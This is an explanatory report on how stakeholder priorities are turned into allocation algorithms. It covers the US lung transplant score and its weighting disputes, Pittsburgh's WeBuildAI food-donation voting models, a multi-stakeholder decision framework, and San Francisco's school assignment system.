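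Participants compared six criteria: urgency, survival after transplant, being under 18, biology that makes a match hard to find, past living organ donation, and efficient placement. The six criteria form 15 pairs, and a sixteenth question split efficiency into two parts. The average participant finished in eight minutes, or about 30 seconds per comparison. People's answers to such questions can change from one day to the next.

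When the six groups of participants were counted equally, children received the most weight (22%), followed by survival after transplant (19%), urgency and hard-to-match biology (18% each), past living donors (11%) and efficiency (10%). The groups differed a good deal. Only hospital professionals ranked urgency first. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors and offer them to hospitals, ranked past living donors first, whereas every other group ranked them last or second to last. These staff, who have to arrange the flights, also gave efficiency more weight than any other group did.

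The clearest disagreement was over urgency and survival. The old policy's medical score gave urgency two thirds of the weight and survival one third. When asked to divide the weight between the same two criteria, the general public nearly reversed it, giving urgency 36% and survival 64%. Hospital professionals came closest to the old policy, at 56% and 44%. Individual patients and hospital professionals gave extreme ratings in both directions, which averaged out to moderate weights. If half the participants rate urgency nine times as important as survival and the other half do the opposite, the average gives the two criteria equal weight, even though no participant holds that view.

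Counting the groups equally also has a large effect in such a small sample. About 86 participants were hospital professionals and about 61 were patients, which leaves 49 people across the other four groups, or about 12 per group. On average, a member of one of those four groups therefore counted about seven times as much as a hospital professional. Counting every person equally would have tilted the result towards the hospitals. Neither rule is neutral, and Alcorn reported both results. He also warned the committee that the exercise was not an opinion survey and that members should read the comments alongside the ratings.

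One of those comments changed the system more than the ratings did. Several participants objected that the exercise asked about survival for one year after a transplant, which they thought was too short. Statisticians told the committee that they could predict five-year survival about as reliably, so the committee changed the score to measure that instead.

### What the old policy had preferred

OPTN also wanted to know what trade-offs its existing policy made. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) inferred them from 6,466 computer-generated rankings for adult donors' lungs in 2018, averaging 402 candidates each. Revealed preference analysis infers priorities from past decisions, usually people's choices, but here the researchers applied it to the output of a fixed set of rules.

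They fitted a points formula to reproduce the old rankings as closely as possible. Each point on the old 0-to-100 medical score added 0.040, and each mile of distance subtracted 0.007. An identical blood type added 2.016 more than a merely compatible one. Being under 12 subtracted 1.601, because adults came first for adult donors' lungs. The formula's rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the old ones.

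The coefficients gave 25 points of medical need the same weight as 143 miles. A candidate with a score of 45 would therefore rank ahead of one with a score of 70 who was 150 miles farther away. Nobody at OPTN had voted for that exchange rate, and Stewart and colleagues caution that it may not match what the policymakers intended. They also caution that it is a blend, because under the real rules distance had no effect within a zone but overrode every other factor across a boundary.

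To express the result as weights, they compared the points for the best and worst values of each characteristic in the data. Distance ranged from 0 to 4,415 miles, which made a difference of 30.907 points. All four characteristics together could make a difference of 38.373 points, so distance had 81% of the weight. Medical priority had 10%.

The 81% became the best-known number in the whole project, and it depends heavily on those 4,415 miles. Surgeons would hardly ever send lungs that far. If the longest distance under consideration is shorter, the same formula gives very different weights:

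| Longest distance | Weight of distance | Weight of medical priority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,415 miles | 81% | 10% |
| 1,000 miles | 48% | 27% |
| 500 miles | 32% | 35% |

Every row describes the same policy, in which 25 points of medical need are worth 143 miles. The weights differ only because the range of distances differs from row to row.

This dependence on range also underlies the most serious objection to how OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process. Participants compared "placement efficiency" with "medical urgency" without being given a range for either. One person may have pictured a flight across the continent and another a drive to the next city. The project then compared the participants' 10% weight for efficiency with the old policy's 81%. Part of that gap reflected a real difference in priorities, and part came from comparing unlike ranges. The size of the gap therefore means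 little, but its direction is probably right, since Alcorn notes that distance still outweighed the other factors at less extreme ranges, though by much less.

The move from one-year to five-year survival raises the same problem. If survival is worth 25 points on a linear scale, each expected day is worth 0.068 points over one year but only 0.014 over five. Predictions over five years also differ more between patients, which partly offsets the drop. But participants had weighed survival over one year, and nobody asked them to weigh it again over five.

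### Choosing the weights

The committee used the public's weights to decide which policies to simulate, rather than adopting them outright. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses US transplant data, ran four sets of weights through a computer model of the waiting list, then six more. The six sets gave efficiency a weight of 10%, 15% or 20%, and weighted urgency either the same as survival or twice as much.

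| Policy | Deaths on the waiting list | Recipients dead within two years | Median distance (miles) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old policy | 435 | 23.4% | 195 |
| Efficiency 10%, urgency equal to survival | 260 | 23.4% | 353 |
| Efficiency 15%, urgency equal to survival | 269 | 23.6% | 283 |
| Efficiency 20%, urgency equal to survival | 280 | 24.1% | 236 |
| Efficiency 10%, urgency double | 231 | 23.7% | 345 |

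The simulations predicted far fewer deaths on the waiting list under every version than under the old policy. Lungs would travel farther, and less urgent candidates would wait longer. Between the two rounds, the committee had used trade-off curves, which show how much a policy loses on one goal as it gains on another, to narrow down the weights to simulate next. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had produced the curves by applying machine learning to data from the same simulator. One curve showed that raising the weight for children above 30% would bring them no further benefit. Others let the committee ask how much more urgent an adult would have to be to rank above a child.

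OPTN also put a sensitivity tool online. Before and after the policy took effect, anyone could adjust the weights and see how sample rankings changed. The tool showed who would move up or down a particular list, which is easier to grasp than a percentage, but it couldn't show what would happen to thousands of people over several years.

The Board received the final proposal in December 2021. The committee had chosen the weights in the second row of the simulation table:

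| Criterion | Old policy, inferred | 196 participants | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Age | 4% (against under-12s) | 22% (for under-18s) | 20% (for under-18s) |
| Hard-to-match biology | 5% (blood type only) | 18% | 15% |
| Past living donor | none | 11% | 5% |
| Distance and other efficiency | 81% | 10% | 10% |

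The new score is much closer to what participants wanted than the old policy was, but the committee still departed considerably from their weights. It gave urgency and survival a combined 50%, whereas participants had given them 37%, and it gave past living donors less than half the weight participants had. Committee members had also done the exercise themselves, and their two highest weights were 27% for urgency and 26% for children.

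The choice to weight urgency and survival equally shows how much the committee's discretion mattered. In the simulations, giving urgency twice the weight of survival led to 29 fewer deaths on the waiting list. Equal weights lowered the death rate within two years of a transplant by 0.27 percentage points, which would prevent 29 deaths only over more than 10,000 transplants. At 20% efficiency, equal weights led to slightly more deaths after transplant, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise. On these two measures, doubling urgency looks better. The committee had reasons to choose equal weights, since participants had leaned towards survival and its goal was five-year survival, which a two-year death rate only partly captures. But someone who cares most about preventing deaths on the waiting list can cite the simulation results for the option the committee did not choose.

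The published record also contains discrepancies. In their briefing, Miller and Alcorn justify one simulated policy by saying that participants gave hard-to-match biology about 40% of the weight, but Alcorn's own report of the exercise puts it at 18%. (Biology and the priority for children add up to 40%, so someone may have combined them.) The published weights from the committee's own exercise add up to 91%, which is too far from 100% for rounding to explain. Outsiders can see these discrepancies only because OPTN published so much, and neither seems to have affected the final weights.

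### One child against one adult

The computer rates each candidate from 0 to 100 on each characteristic and multiplies the rating by that characteristic's weight. Urgency has a weight of 25%, so a candidate who rates 75.608 for urgency gets 18.902 points. Candidates under 18 get 20 points for their age, and everyone else gets none.

A 15-year-old gets 20 points for age, which is 80% of the 25 available for urgency. If a 15-year-old who rates 5 for urgency and an adult who rates 85 are equal in every other way, they tie, because the teenager gets 1.25 points for urgency plus the 20 for age, and the adult gets 21.25 for urgency. A one-point change in the adult's rating would break the tie, putting the adult ahead at 86 or behind at 84.

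Those 80 rating points don't correspond to a fixed number of days, because the urgency scale is curved. A day less to live raises the rating much more for someone with a few days left than for someone with most of a year. The committee argued that this was fair because someone who can wait four days loses a quarter of their remaining chances when a day passes, while someone who can wait 100 days loses one hundredth. For survival after a transplant, the committee kept a straight line, on which every day counts the same, because the aim there is to get the most benefit from each pair of lungs. Choosing the curve is as much a moral judgement as choosing the weight, though people rarely argue about it.

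A scale's range also affects how much a published weight influences the ranking. If survival ratings ran from zero to five years and nearly every candidate had an expected survival of three to four, survival could separate those candidates by at most five of its 25 points. The priority for children always gives them 20 points more than adults.

OPTN used pairwise comparisons only for the criteria and rated every candidate on a fixed scale, so a new arrival on the waiting list cannot reverse the order of two people already on it. Decision analysts often object that the analytic hierarchy process allows this kind of "rank reversal", which can happen when people compare the options themselves in pairs.

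### What happened after March 2023

Early results look very good. Mary Raddawi and colleagues at Columbia University compared three groups of patients: those listed before November 2017, when lungs first went to a wider area; those listed between then and March 2023; and those listed in the score's first year. The study covered 24,368 patients, according to OR Manager. MedPath's *New lung allocation system reduces waitlist deaths* reports that the share who died or became too ill for a transplant fell from 11.2% to 4.1%, and from 34.5% to 6.5% among the sickest 5%.

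The score probably explains only part of the fall in waiting-list deaths. The higher figures seem to come from the period before November 2017, so the comparison combines the effects of two reforms. The study may also have followed patients listed in the last year for less time, and so recorded fewer of their deaths. And a before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of a new policy from the effects of other changes, such as those in the supply of donors, the machines that keep lungs usable outside the body, and hospitals' decisions about whom to list. But the fall is consistent with the simulations, which predicted 40% fewer waiting-list deaths, and it is largest among the patients the score was meant to help most.

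The committee gave a quarter of the score's weight to five-year survival after transplant. It is too early to know whether this has lengthened lives, because nobody who received lungs under the score will reach five years before March 2028.

OPTN also monitors the score itself. Weiss and Hawkins (2024), in *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report*, arranged their results by the score's criteria, so readers can look up the results for the patients each weight concerns. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review from February 2026, finds better access for short people, women and some patients whose antibodies rule out many donors. Patients with the most antibodies and people with blood type O are still at a disadvantage.

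### The mistake about blood type O

Candidates with blood type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to candidates of any blood type. The old policy protected type O candidates by ranking people with the donor's exact blood type above those with a compatible one within the same zone and age group, regardless of medical need. In Stewart and colleagues' formula, that protection was equivalent to 288 miles of distance.

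The new score replaced the rule with up to five points for each candidate, depending on how few donors their blood type allows. Five points equal only 20 rating points of urgency, so a somewhat sicker type A candidate could now receive type O lungs ahead of a type O candidate, who could not receive type A lungs.

The committee should have been able to see this in the simulations, but an error in how they handled blood type made the new scale look safe for type O candidates. Within months of the launch, monitoring showed that type O candidates were getting fewer transplants than the simulations had predicted. OPTN changed the blood type scale on 27 September 2023 to give type O candidates more points relative to everyone else, according to its *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*.

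The correction left the weight for blood type at 5%, so someone who checked only the published weights would have missed both the original problem and the correction. Participants in the 2020 exercise wanted to help people who are hard to match, and the weights reflected that wish reasonably well. The harm came from a rating scale and simulation code, which the public had no practical way to judge.

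The repair was also only partial. OPTN (2025) records that the lung committee met two years later to plan a response to continuing concerns about type O candidates' access to transplants.

### More weight for distance

By then the score faced a different complaint, about "allocation out of sequence". This is OPTN's term for when organ procurement organisations skip people on the ranking to offer an organ to someone lower down, for instance because they fear losing it while hospital after hospital declines. The practice undermines the purpose of public weights, because whoever skips people replaces the published trade-offs with their own. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, linked a rise in the practice to the introduction of the lung score. The Board asked the lung committee for changes.

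The committee modelled several options in a few weeks. It found that deaths on the waiting list rose once efficiency had more than 15% of the weight, and that skipping was already declining and, for lungs, approaching its level before the score was introduced. According to the minutes in OPTN (2025), the committee's members were all uncomfortable with changing anything at that point. They then voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that if the Board insisted on acting, the most responsible option was to raise efficiency's weight to 15% and use a new scale for distance. The Board adopted that option as an emergency measure on 20 November 2025, by 30 votes to 2.

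OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the revised weights. Efficiency rose from 10% to 15%, and the other weights shrank in proportion, leaving urgency and survival at 23.61% each and the priority for children at 18.89%. The priority for children is therefore still worth 80% of the full range of urgency, but the full range of efficiency is now worth 64% of it, up from 40%. This change made distance count about 59% more against every medical criterion, before any effect of the new scale.

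In the 2021 simulations, such a step, from 10% to 15%, had shortened the median journey by 70 miles and added nine deaths on the waiting list. That simulation used slightly different weights and handled blood type incorrectly, so the nine deaths are only a rough estimate of the effect's size. The committee's newer modelling suggested that the revised distance scale would prevent most of the harm to children and type O candidates, but that short people would remain vulnerable.

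In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups asked why the Board had acted without consulting the public and against its own experts. They also objected that the change took points from blood type and short stature. Those two criteria together lost less than 0.6 points, while urgency and survival lost nearly 2.8. Some later comments accuse the Board of ignoring the committee's recommendation. The Board overrode the committee's preference for waiting, but it adopted the committee's own fallback.

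The public could comment on the change only after it had taken effect, from 20 May to 3 July 2026 (OPTN, 2026). ISHLT (2026), the international society of heart and lung transplant specialists, strongly opposed the change for lack of evidence. LifeLink of Georgia, an organ procurement organisation, supported efforts to reduce skipping but wanted the Board to explain why it had departed from the committee's advice. In June a Board member asked for public figures on skipping by organ to judge the effect on lungs. Those figures could settle the argument, but OPTN (2026) was still developing them.

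OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the revised score is in use. The emergency measure expires 12 months after it took effect unless the Board adopts or replaces it. The Lung Transplant Foundation says notice of the change went out on 7 May 2026, which would put the deadline in May 2027.

OPTN had planned to give several organs such a score, starting with lungs. It had already asked people to rank their priorities for heart allocation, and ISHLT (2024) supported the results with a few exceptions. OPTN later paused the work on other organs. When the Board voted on the lung score in November 2025, its members were also discussing how the decision would affect restarting that work.

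## Food donation in Pittsburgh: stakeholder models that vote

The public and hospital professionals disagreed about urgency and survival, but OPTN's lung committee ended up with one set of weights, which does not show that disagreement. A food-donation project in Pittsburgh tried to keep such disagreements inside the system. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the people involved in the service each built a computer model of their own priorities. For every donation, each model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

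The Pittsburgh service 412 Food Rescue collects food that shops and canteens would otherwise throw away. A dispatcher chooses a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations and often picks whichever organisation comes to mind. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The service wanted an algorithm to reduce this workload and spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to balance equity (giving more to those in greater need) against efficiency (short journeys). The two conflict because donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so the nearest recipient is often not the neediest.

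### A model of each person

The researchers first chose which facts about a recipient the models could use. They drew on interviews with 31 people, including five food-pantry clients, reported in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017). They kept the factors that interviewees mentioned most often and that had reliable data. The eight factors were travel time, number of clients, the neighbourhood's income, poverty rate and access to fresh food, the time since the last donation, the number of recent donations, and whether the food was a common type such as bread. Interviewees also cared about how fast an organisation could hand out food, but this was not among the eight, so the models could not include it.

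Twenty-three participants then built models: three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented recipients should get a donation. For example, one might be 10 minutes away in an area with 10% poverty, and the other 40 minutes away in an area with 40% poverty. Unlike the analytic hierarchy process used for lungs, these questions gave actual minutes and percentages, so participants didn't have to guess the range.

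A simple form of machine learning turned the answers into weights. For person i, a recipient with features x gets the score

μ_i(x) = β_i · x,

which multiplies each feature by that person's weight for it and adds up the results. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model assumes that each judgement equals the score plus a random error from a normal distribution. If all errors are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, the probability that the person prefers x to y is

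Φ([μ_i(x) − μ_i(y)] / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of σ√2 gives 84%. The software looks for the weights that best fit the person's answers. A linear score cannot represent every view, and several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones. Adding curved terms captured this but slightly lowered accuracy, probably because there were too few answers to fit them.

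In the second session, participants wrote explicit rules that gave points to each factor, then tried the rules on a few new comparisons. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their machine-learning models.

In the third session, participants answered 50 new comparisons, and the researchers tested how well each person's two models predicted the answers. They showed participants the models as graphs labelled only X and Y, and went through every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Across the 14 people with complete results, the machine-learning models predicted 83% of answers on average and the explicit rules 78%. Of the 15 people who completed all the individual sessions, ten chose the machine-learning model to represent them and five chose their own rules. Lee and colleagues draw no general conclusion about accuracy, since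 the sample was small and many participants had trained the machine-learning model last.

Some participants had reasons to distrust their own answers. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his explicit rules, although they predicted only 76% of his answers and the model built from his comparisons predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case choices. A staff member whose two models also conflicted chose the one built from comparisons because she found it more realistic. It favoured short journeys because the comparisons had made her think of daily logistics, while her explicit rules favoured poor neighbourhoods. The way the researchers asked the question therefore influenced which values she expressed, and someone who saw only her final model would not know about the more egalitarian one she had rejected.

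### Adding up the votes

The project used the Borda count to combine the models' rankings. With m recipients, the one a model ranks first gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. The recipient with the most points across all models comes first.

Suppose three recipients could take a donation. A is 5 minutes away in an area with 15% poverty, B is 35 minutes away in an area with 50%, and C is 15 minutes away in an area with 20%. Each model scores a recipient by taking the area's poverty rate and subtracting w points per minute of driving, so w is the number of points of poverty needed to offset one more minute of driving.

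| Model | w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff member | 2 | 5 | −20 | −10 | A, C, B |
| Recipient organisation | 0.2 | 14 | 43 | 17 | B, C, A |
| Volunteer | 0.8 | 11 | 22 | 8 | B, A, C |

First place is worth two points and second place is worth one. B gets 4 points, A gets 3 and C gets 2, so B receives the food.

All but one of the Pittsburgh participants, however, thought that influence should depend on a person's role rather than be equal. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, mainly because staff know the whole operation, and gave recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each group's votes were split evenly among its members, so one staff member counted about five times as much as one recipient organisation. With those group weights, A gets 111 points in the example, B gets 86 and C gets 70. A would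 win even if the donors, whom the example leaves out, all put B first. The division of votes between groups can therefore decide who gets the food, even if the individual models are built carefully.

Under the Borda count, adding options can reverse the ranking of two existing ones. Suppose votes are equal again and two more pantries are open, one 8 minutes away with 12% poverty and one 9 minutes away with 10%. Both are farther away and less needy than A, so every model ranks them below A. But the staff member's model ranks them above B, which lowers B's score relative to A's. A now beats B by 9 points to 8, although every model still ranks A and B in the same order as before. The lung score's fixed scales prevent such reversals.

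Lee and colleagues chose the rule because it is simple and copes well with imperfect estimates of people's preferences, as some of them had shown in earlier work. In a later simulation, *Democracy on Rugged Landscapes* (2026) found it the most robust of the classical voting rules on moderately complex problems, assuming voters are sincere. Participants in Pittsburgh liked that every recipient got a score, and some called the method democratic. But three found it hard to think of an alternative, so their approval is weaker evidence for choosing this rule over others.

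A simpler option would be to average the weights into a single model. In the example, the average w is 1, and the averaged model also chooses B. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) cites a finding that such averaging can give minority preferences less than their share of influence, so it has each model vote separately. Even with separate votes, the Borda count doesn't guarantee minorities a share of influence, because the same majority can win the vote on every donation.

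### Who disagreed, and by how much

Separate models show that the staff member's exchange rate between poverty and minutes was ten times the recipient organisation's, which a single published weight of one percentage point of poverty per minute would hide. They also let an auditor look up how each group ranked the recipient that got the food, or remove one group's votes and count how many decisions change.

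The tool shows dispatchers the top 12 recipients for a donation, each with its Borda score as a share of the maximum and its average rank in each stakeholder group. It also highlights features on which a recipient is in the top 10%, such as a high poverty rate. The dispatcher makes the final choice, and may know things that are not in the data, such as which organisation bakes peach pies. Seven participants also wanted to see each group's first choice, because the top 12 often included none of these first choices.

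Comparing models also corrected some assumptions. Staff had expected volunteers to care most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and one staff member wondered whether she had been listening mainly to the people who complained. Staff also found that they disagreed with each other about which size of organisation to favour and how much weight to give poverty. Everyone preferred needier recipients, other things being equal, so the disagreement was mostly about how much each factor should count against the others. Staff gave travel time and the time since the last donation far more weight than other factors, whereas the other groups spread their weight more evenly.

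This openness did not always increase trust. One volunteer, who cared most about poverty, income and access to food, saw that staff gave these factors little weight, and trusted the organisation less afterwards. She still considered the algorithm fair because many people had built it. Participants generally said that their involvement made both the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer, and eight became more sympathetic towards the organisation. These participants had spent hours with the researchers, and one said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to trust them. The researchers did not ask non-participants whether they would trust the result.

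### Results on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the 23 models on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had handled between March and August 2018. The Gini index in the table measures inequality on a scale from 0, where every organisation gets the same number of donations, to 100, where one organisation gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
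| Donations to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The project was about trading equity against efficiency, but the models did better on both, probably because dispatchers working from memory were doing worse than they needed to on each. A trade-off becomes unavoidable only when nobody can improve one value without losing some of the other.

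These results show that a consistent ranking can outperform overworked dispatchers, but they don't show that the voting was responsible. The only other comparison was with random selection, which spread donations even more evenly (a Gini index of 32) but ignored need. A short rule written by one experienced dispatcher might have done about as well as 23 models. The simulation also applied only some of the constraints dispatchers face. It filtered out organisations that were closed or did not handle that type of food, but a real organisation can also decline a donation.

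The study did not test the system in daily use or with groups whose views were sharply opposed. It also left out the people who eat the food, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know how the service operates and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. All but one of the participants were white. Lee and colleagues think it is virtually impossible for people to gain by misreporting their priorities, because the same model votes on many unpredictable donations. But a large pantry can predict that reporting a preference for large organisations will help it, and only a field trial could show whether this matters.

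The service later adopted a simpler tool. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes Suggested Nonprofits, a feature of the software that 412 Food Rescue uses. The feature grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee, the first author of *WeBuildAI*, but the description mentions no voting models. Suggested Nonprofits removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves others up the list if they are nearby or have gone a while without a donation, the two factors that staff had weighted most. It leaves out local food insecurity because the data have geographical gaps, so the factors that mattered most to the disappointed volunteer still have no effect. Food Rescue Hero reports that organisations that used to get few donations received more in the tool's first months, but gives no figures.

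### What carries over to high-risk decisions

A pantry that misses a delivery on Monday can get one on Thursday, so later deliveries can make up for one bad decision. Someone who misses a donor organ may die before another becomes available. Always losing the vote can also seriously harm a minority, even if each decision is small.

The procedure for building and checking individual models carries over to high-risk decisions, as does keeping the models separate. A hospital could ask patients, nurses and surgeons to compare cases, let them correct the models built from their answers, and publish how far the groups disagree. It should ask them about values and use evidence to settle facts, since a vote cannot establish whether a tumour is malignant. Hard constraints, such as a ban on discrimination, would have to apply before the voting starts, much as the Pittsburgh system removed closed organisations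 before ranking the rest. Medical models with hundreds of factors would also be harder to check than Pittsburgh's models, which had eight.

### Choosing the rule that combines people's views

Lee and colleagues built models from real people's answers and used one voting rule throughout. In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) instead wrote the stakeholder preferences themselves and compared several voting rules on two high-stakes problems.

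Their framework begins with an ordinary prediction model, which estimates the probability of each outcome o if the system takes action a for a person with characteristics x. Each stakeholder i then has a reward function R_i, which says on a scale from 0 to 1 how desirable each combination of action and outcome is. The stakeholder's expected reward from an action is

E_i(a) = Σ_o P(o | x, a) × R_i(x, a, o).

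A compromise function combines the stakeholders' expected rewards and selects an action. For example, a lender might choose between three policies for a group of risky applicants. If it lends the full amount, 20% will repay everything, 40% will repay part and 40% will repay nothing. The bank's rewards for those outcomes are 1, 0.25 and 0, so its expected reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.30. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

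| Policy | Bank | Applicants | Regulator | Total | Lowest | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lend the full amount | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.210 |
| Lend a smaller amount | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.55 | 0.231 |
| Refuse | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.016 |

Maximising total satisfaction selects the full loan. "Maximin", which maximises the lowest reward, selects the smaller loan. So does maximising the product of the rewards, which penalises any policy that leaves a stakeholder with a reward close to zero. Vineis and colleagues also test rules that compare each stakeholder's reward with the highest reward that stakeholder could have received.

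Maximin protects the stakeholder with the lowest reward, who may not be the most vulnerable. Under the full loan that stakeholder is the bank, so maximin picks the smaller loan, and the applicants lose 0.40 so that the bank can gain 0.25. This result depends on how the rewards are scaled. Putting every stakeholder on a scale from 0 to 1 treats the difference between a bank's best and worst result on a loan as equal to the difference between an applicant's. If the bank's rewards counted double, the total would also favour the smaller loan, by 2.40 to 2.30.

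The first case study uses data from Lending Club, an online lender. The system can grant a loan, offer a lower amount or refuse, and the borrower repays fully, partially or not at all. The stakeholders are a bank that wants profit, an applicant who wants credit, and a regulator who wants both financial stability and access to credit for vulnerable people. The second case study uses data from a randomised experiment on whether home visits improve infants' cognitive test scores. The system decides which children get visits, on behalf of a healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent.

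In the lending case, strategies that only predicted repayment or served a single stakeholder tended to do well on accuracy but worse on demographic parity, which compares how often different groups get loans. They also recommended a narrower range of actions. More training data and stronger prediction models improved these strategies' accuracy and profit, but brought no comparable gains on the other measures. When Vineis and colleagues made the stakeholders more self-interested, performance and fairness conflicted more. In the infant-health case, maximising test scores alone meant recommending visits for every child, although the provider also had to consider costs.

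The compromises' better fairness results are not very surprising, since the regulator's rewards already favoured access for vulnerable borrowers. Vineis and colleagues based the rewards on typical interests, added random noise, and left asking real banks, borrowers and parents to future work. The experiments therefore show how the rules behave once preferences are known.

The framework can also choose among the rules. Users list the measures they care about, such as profit and demographic parity, and give each a weight. The software rescales every measure so that the worst strategy on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1, then picks the strategy with the highest weighted total. This method has the same range problem as the lung weights. Suppose strategy X scores 80 for profit and 70 for fairness, strategy Y scores 60 and 85, and both measures have equal weight. With only these two on the list,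 they tie. Adding a third strategy that scores 0 for profit and 90 for fairness makes Y the winner, while adding one that scores 90 and 0 makes X the winner. The third strategy loses both times but changes the result, so an auditor needs to know which strategies were on the list as well as how users weighted the measures.

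## School assignment in San Francisco: stated values the system did not deliver

Like the Pittsburgh models and Vineis and colleagues' compromises, San Francisco's public school assignment system starts from people's preferences over a given set of options. Since 2011, families have ranked schools, and a matching algorithm that follows a fixed procedure and does not use machine learning has allocated the places. The San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) had stated what it wanted the system to achieve, but its Board of Education voted in December 2018 to replace it after finding that segregation had increased and many parents were dissatisfied.

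### How the algorithm assigns places

Families can rank as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they like. Each school gives priority first to siblings of current pupils, then to children from the areas with the lowest test scores (a priority called CTIP1). Children who live near the school also get some priority, and a lottery breaks ties.

The district uses a variant of a procedure called top trading cycles. The standard version links each school to the child with the highest priority there, and each child to their favourite school with places left. Wherever these links form a loop, every child in the loop gets the school they want. The procedure then repeats with the remaining children and places.

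Suppose three schools, East, West and South, have one place each. Ben has the highest priority at East but prefers West, and Ana has the highest priority at West but prefers East, so they swap. Cleo also wants East and has a higher priority there than Ana, but Ana gets the place because Ben traded it to her. Cleo gets South. Nobody can now do better without someone else doing worse, and Cleo could not have got into East by submitting a different list. The algorithm therefore satisfies families' preferences efficiently but does not always follow the schools' priorities.

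The district policy's main stated goals were to reverse racial isolation and the concentration of underserved students in the same schools, provide equitable access to opportunities, and be transparent at every stage. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, grouped these and some secondary aims into four values, then worked out what would have to be true for the procedure to serve each one.

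| Value | How the procedure expressed it | What had to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency, predictability and simplicity | A clearly defined rule that families gain nothing by gaming | Families can find, understand and trust the explanation |
| Equity and diversity | Any child can apply anywhere, and underserved children get priority | Families can all take part equally, and can use any school they may apply to |
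| Good schools | Schools compete for applicants | Families judge quality accurately, and schools can respond |
| Community and continuity | Priority for siblings and local children | Schools have room for them |

### Where the assumptions failed

Robertson and colleagues applied value-sensitive design to a system that had been running for almost a decade. They interviewed 13 parents and analysed 128 Reddit posts by 83 people with first-hand experience of the system. They also drew on a presentation by the district's African American Parent Advisory Council and data on 4,594 kindergarten applicants from 2017. The interviews provide little information about the families the district most wanted to help. Of the 12 parents who described their background, one reported a low income, none identified as Black, and all lived in households where a parent had a university degree. The application data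 cover a much broader group.

The rule was clear on paper, but none of the parents in the interviews felt they clearly understood it. One compared touring schools to a full-time job. Parents call the system "the lottery", and many believe it is mostly or entirely random. Chance actually only breaks ties, but ties matter a great deal at popular schools. If 60 children with the same priority want the last 20 places, mostly chance decides who gets them, so even a family that understands the rule may not be able to predict where its child will go.

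Some parents tried to game the system anyway. One had heard both that it was best to list many schools and that listing only two would improve the odds of getting one of them. The second tip is wrong, at least within a single round, because leaving schools off a list cannot help a child get into the others. Robertson and colleagues suggest that strategic behaviour may be more common among privileged families, since families without CTIP1 priority ranked 11.6 schools on average and those with it ranked 5.5. This is weak evidence of gaming, as they partly acknowledge. Families without the priority had more need of alternatives, since only 58% of their children got their first choice, compared with 96% of children with it.

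Despite that 96%, the children with priority enrolled in schools where an average of 45.0% of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57.2% at other children's schools. The priority children's neighbourhood schools averaged 31.6%, so the system closed about half of the gap. Test results are only a rough measure of what a school offers, but the remaining difference is large. One parent without a car said a counsellor had suggested a school three blocks uphill for a kindergartner with special needs. The advisory council has also warned that Black students face racism in racially diverse classrooms, which gives some families a reason not to apply to schools with better test results.

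The algorithm did not directly promote diversity. Its designers assumed that each school's applicants would be mixed, but families' preferences differed by race and income. Suppose two groups of 100 children apply to two schools with 100 places each. If 80 children in the first group and 20 in the second prefer one school, and the rest prefer the other, the algorithm can give all 200 their first choice and leave each school 80% one group. In San Francisco, many schools ended up more segregated than their neighbourhoods. SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025) attributes the increase in segregation to the assignment system. A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that, particularly as the city had used other forms of school choice for decades before 2011.

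Competition was supposed to improve the schools that few families chose. But parents relied heavily on other parents' opinions and on test scores, which closely track a school's resources and demographics. Popular schools had far too many applicants, while poorly resourced ones struggled to fill their places and lacked the means to attract more students. Enrollment at elementary schools came to range from about 100 to nearly 700 students.

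The priority for local children failed because the district had drawn some attendance areas with more children than the local school could hold, so living nearby did not guarantee a place. Children from one neighbourhood could end up spread across all 72 schools, and some parents felt this undermined their sense of community.

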